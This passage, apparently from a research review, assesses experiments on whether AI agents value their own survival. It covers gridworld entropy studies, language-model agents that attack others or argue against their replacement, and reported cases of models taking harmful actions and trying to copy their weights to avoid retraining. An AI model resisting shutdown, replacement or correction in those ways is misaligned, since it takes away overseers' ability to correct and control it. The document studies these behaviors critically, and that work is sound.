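A hypothetical example shows how much a second test can add. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be terminal, to reason afresh, or to follow a narrow stored rule. The probability that it copies itself after the cancellation is 0.95 if it is terminal, 0.05 if it reasons afresh, and 0.90 if it follows the stored rule. An agent that copies itself then has a 50% chance of being terminal. Suppose it also copies itself after reviewing its reasons, for which the probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.10, in the same order. Its chance of being terminal rises to about 91%, provided the two results are independent within each kind of agent.

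Another test requires the agent to keep learning. Singh and colleagues explain that if an animal finds something rewarding only because it predicted food, it loses its appeal unless food often follows. The opportunity to explore keeps its appeal even when food doesn't follow, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. An experimenter could similarly let an agent avoid shutdown many times with no benefit to its other goals, and see whether it stops avoiding shutdown. The result might be a matter of degree, because Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational line separates doing something for its own sake from doing it for an external reward. They reason that behaviors differ gradually in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success.

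### Gridworld agents with known objectives

Altman compared agents that maximized their time alive with agents that maximized task reward, so their drives were known in advance. The agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid containing a goal cell and a trap that shut them down. Altman recorded 30 runs of each kind of agent, and 30 of an agent that moved at random. Each run had 100 steps, with seven numbers per step: the agent's two coordinates, its action, its reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal, and whether it was still alive.

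A model called a quantum Boltzmann machine then learned to represent these records using eight hidden units. It ran on ordinary hardware, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics. Altman divided the hidden units into two halves and calculated the von Neumann entropy of one half, which measures how uncertain its state is. Altman hypothesized that records from terminal agents would produce higher entropy.

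The two kinds of agent differed in entropy by 0.381 on average. Altman reports in a footnote that a later run with nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577. The method combined entropy with several other measures and classified every agent correctly, but with 30 runs of each kind, the true error rate for either kind could still be as high as about 10%.

Altman also tested blends, with 11 values of α from 0 to 1 and 20 runs for each. Average entropy rose with α, with a correlation of 0.934. This correlation overstates how well a single run shows how much an agent values existing, because averaging hides the variation between runs. Entropy averaged 0.60 at α = 0 and 0.84 at α = 1, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.37. If individual runs are roughly normally distributed, a purely terminal agent's run has higher entropy than a purely instrumental agent's only about 70% of the time.

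Altman reports several failures too:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New environment, a one-dimensional corridor, without retraining | Gap of −0.035 |
| Control agents designed as mimics | 40% to 75% wrongly classified as terminal |
| Control agents with high-entropy behavior | 40% wrongly classified as terminal |
| Grid enlarged from 10 × 10 to 20 × 20 | Gap falls from 0.863 to 0.232 |
| Grid enlarged to 50 × 50 | Gap falls to 0.0025 |

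The starting gap of 0.863 in the grid-size test is more than twice the headline figure of 0.381. In another test, with the same number of hidden units but less training, the gap was only 0.0375. The size of the gap depends a lot on details unrelated to the agents' motives.

Altman's agents were also almost certainly not behaviorally equivalent. The entropy is calculated entirely from records of what the agents did and what happened to them. If two agents were equally likely to produce any given record, no calculation on those records could separate them better than guessing. Perfect separation would therefore show that the agents behaved differently. A difference is expected, because an agent that cares only about staying alive has no reason to go to the goal cell, and the records include both reward and closeness to the goal.

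One of Altman's comparisons supports this. The results list a classical Boltzmann machine, which lacks the quantum term, as a failure with 50% accuracy, but its AUC was 0.000. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen terminal record scores higher than a randomly chosen instrumental one, so a method that can't separate them should have an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of zero means every instrumental record scored higher than every terminal one, so the classical model apparently separated the agents perfectly, but in reverse order.

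Altman interprets higher entropy as a sign that the survival drive is tightly integrated with the rest of the representation. The energy function given in the paper doesn't support this reading:

$$H(v) = -\sum_j a_j(v)\, h_j - \Gamma \sum_j \sigma_j^x$$

Here $a_j(v)$ is how strongly the recorded data v push hidden unit j toward one state, $h_j$ is the state of that unit, and the second sum is the quantum term, with strength Γ. Every term involves only one hidden unit, so for any given input the units are independent, the two halves can't be entangled, and the entropy of one half is the sum of the entropies of its four units. A unit's entropy falls when the data push it harder, so the gap could mean only that one kind of record pushes the units harder than the other.

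A better control would use a task that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, which would make the two objectives identical. If the agents also broke ties the same way, the gap should disappear.

### Language models under threat

Researchers usually don't know a language model's objective and have to infer it from behavior. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a 30 × 30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it died when its energy ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompts described the environment and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

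In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure along either a safe path or one through lethal poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial on the safe path, but in only 33.3% of trials on the poisoned one. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both paths.

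All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. A drop from six out of six to two out of six has a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Since three models showed this drop, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but comparisons between individual models are weak.

Refusing to enter the poison is also poor evidence of a terminal drive, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would have good reason to refuse if dying stopped it from bringing the treasure back. The three models that always complied scored an average of 6.7 for progress on the poisoned route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, probably because the poison killed them on the way. A more informative test would let the agent secure the treasure and die immediately afterwards. An instrumental agent should then accept, while an agent that valued its existence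 highly enough should refuse.

The attacks are harder to explain as instrumental, since the agents in that experiment had no other task to survive for. But a model might infer from a prompt about energy, attacks and reproduction that it is supposed to stay alive. The effect of calling the situation a game also shows how much a model's choice can depend on wording.

Role-playing could also explain the results of Migliarini and colleagues, whose models often changed their advice about an upgrade when they switched roles. The researchers also asked models to judge the upgrades as outside evaluators. The choices models made as the replacement mostly matched these neutral judgments, while the models with the highest self-preservation rates often departed from them when they played the deployed system. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from the deployed role, but this doesn't rule out role-playing,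 because the replacement always had better average scores. A model that argued for either side on request would also look more biased when it defended the deployed system.

Other variations come closer to outcome devaluation. In one, the deployed system was a known security risk, so keeping it would harm the company it was supposed to serve. The six models tested still showed self-preservation rates between 30.8% and 78.4%. In another, the researchers told Qwen3-30B to accept replacement. Its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% in the standard version and from 33.2% to 3.2% in the reasoning version. The remaining reversals could come from a terminal drive, but they could also come from a habit of arguing for the assigned role that the instruction only partly overrode.

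More reasoning generally lowered the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% with low reasoning effort to 54.8% with medium and 37.9% with high. An instrumental agent with a stored rule might behave like this, because more reasoning gives it a chance to notice that a better successor serves its goal. However, Migliarini and colleagues also found that longer reasoning sometimes led models to realize they were being tested, and a model that realizes this might hide a terminal drive. They warn against using the benchmark as a training objective, because this could lower the rate without removing its cause.

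Many experiments on self-preservation share these problems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. That judgment rests on two studies, and they rated both as needing caution on every measure of validity.

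Lynch and colleagues (2025) report putting 16 models in crises where a harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal. Models sometimes justified that action by citing their value to the organization, which sounds instrumental, but they might also have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned about how to protect their existing preferences from retraining and sometimes tried to copy out their own weights. The effect shrank substantially when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. That experiment is mainly about preserving preferences, which an agent could want to do whether or not it also valued its own existence.

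In their review, Uuk and colleagues conclude that role-playing, acting out a persona and following instructions could still explain both results. The studies therefore don't yet establish that the models have a survival drive, let alone whether it is terminal or instrumental. Uuk and colleagues also note that neither study covered slower or subtler forms of self-preservation, such as hiding capabilities or gathering resources in advance.

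### Experiments in which behavior evolves

None of these experiments lets differences in motive affect which agents leave copies. A search for studies that evolve reward functions found none that put terminal and instrumental survival drives in competition. The search could have missed such an experiment if researchers working on other questions described it in different terms.

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have run open selection on a large scale, but they did not compare terminal and instrumental survival drives. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations that reached more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Each agent had to collect water, energy and biomass to survive, and could copy itself once it had enough. Copies inherited a small neural network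 with random changes to its weights. The agents had no reward function. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

Agents with a compass evolved to make long journeys inland to find resources, and agents with vision got better at foraging and attacking. But their networks had no memory, so an agent chose each action from what it sensed at that moment. Nothing in such a network corresponds to wanting survival for its own sake or in order to finish some other task. The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce survival behavior without either drive, but it doesn't show which drive selection would favor in agents capable of having one.

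World size is also relevant to the design of a selection experiment. Bejjani and colleagues found that useful behaviors emerged more consistently in larger worlds than in small ones, where early accidents could wipe them out.

The experiment that comes closest to comparing motives is about fear. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated populations of up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each animal inherited four numbers that set how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. It then learned how to behave from scratch, using those rewards. Animals died when they ran out of energy, when predators caught them, or at random with a probability that rose with age. Animals with more energy were more likely to reproduce.

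In three of the five main runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In the other two, the reward for seeing predators became positive, and prey also evolved a strong reward for seeing other prey. One run produced two lineages, one that mostly stayed in groups and another that was better at turning away from predators. Both survived for millions of simulated steps, though the second eventually became more numerous. This suggests that different inherited values can do well for a long time in the same environment. But the two lineages behaved differently, so this isn't a case of selection failing to distinguish agents that behave the same way.

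Fear didn't evolve when Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits that took 10 units of energy from any animal that fell in. They suggest that active hunting was important. The result also fits Samuelson and Swinkels' argument about snakes and mushrooms, since an animal can learn from a fall it survives but not from being eaten. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the pits, unlike the predators, neither moved nor killed directly.

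The inherited fear isn't a terminal survival drive, because the prey get a penalty for seeing a predator and no reward for being alive. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation could test for such a drive directly if each animal inherited a fifth number, a reward for every step it stayed alive. That number would start near zero and change only through mutation and selection. As a control, the researchers could run the same simulation with animals that ignored the fifth number when learning, so that it changed only by chance or through its association with the other four. If the number had no effect on fitness, its average would be equally likely to end above or below zero, and would have a 1 in 32 chance of ending above zero in all five runs.

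The simulation by Masumori and Ikegami could also become a selection experiment. Their agents already reproduce and die, but in the experiment on reproduction they all ran GPT-4o-mini with the same starting prompt, so selection had no inherited difference in motive to act on. The researchers could instruct half of them to value their own existence and give the other half a task that requires them to keep running, then copy each agent's instruction to its offspring. Some of the other experiments limited the population to 60. If each round refilled all 60 places and s were +0.07, the agents told to value their existence would take over about 98% of the time from an even start. If s were only +0.002, they would take over about 53% of the time, and an experimenter would need well over a thousand populations to tell that from chance.
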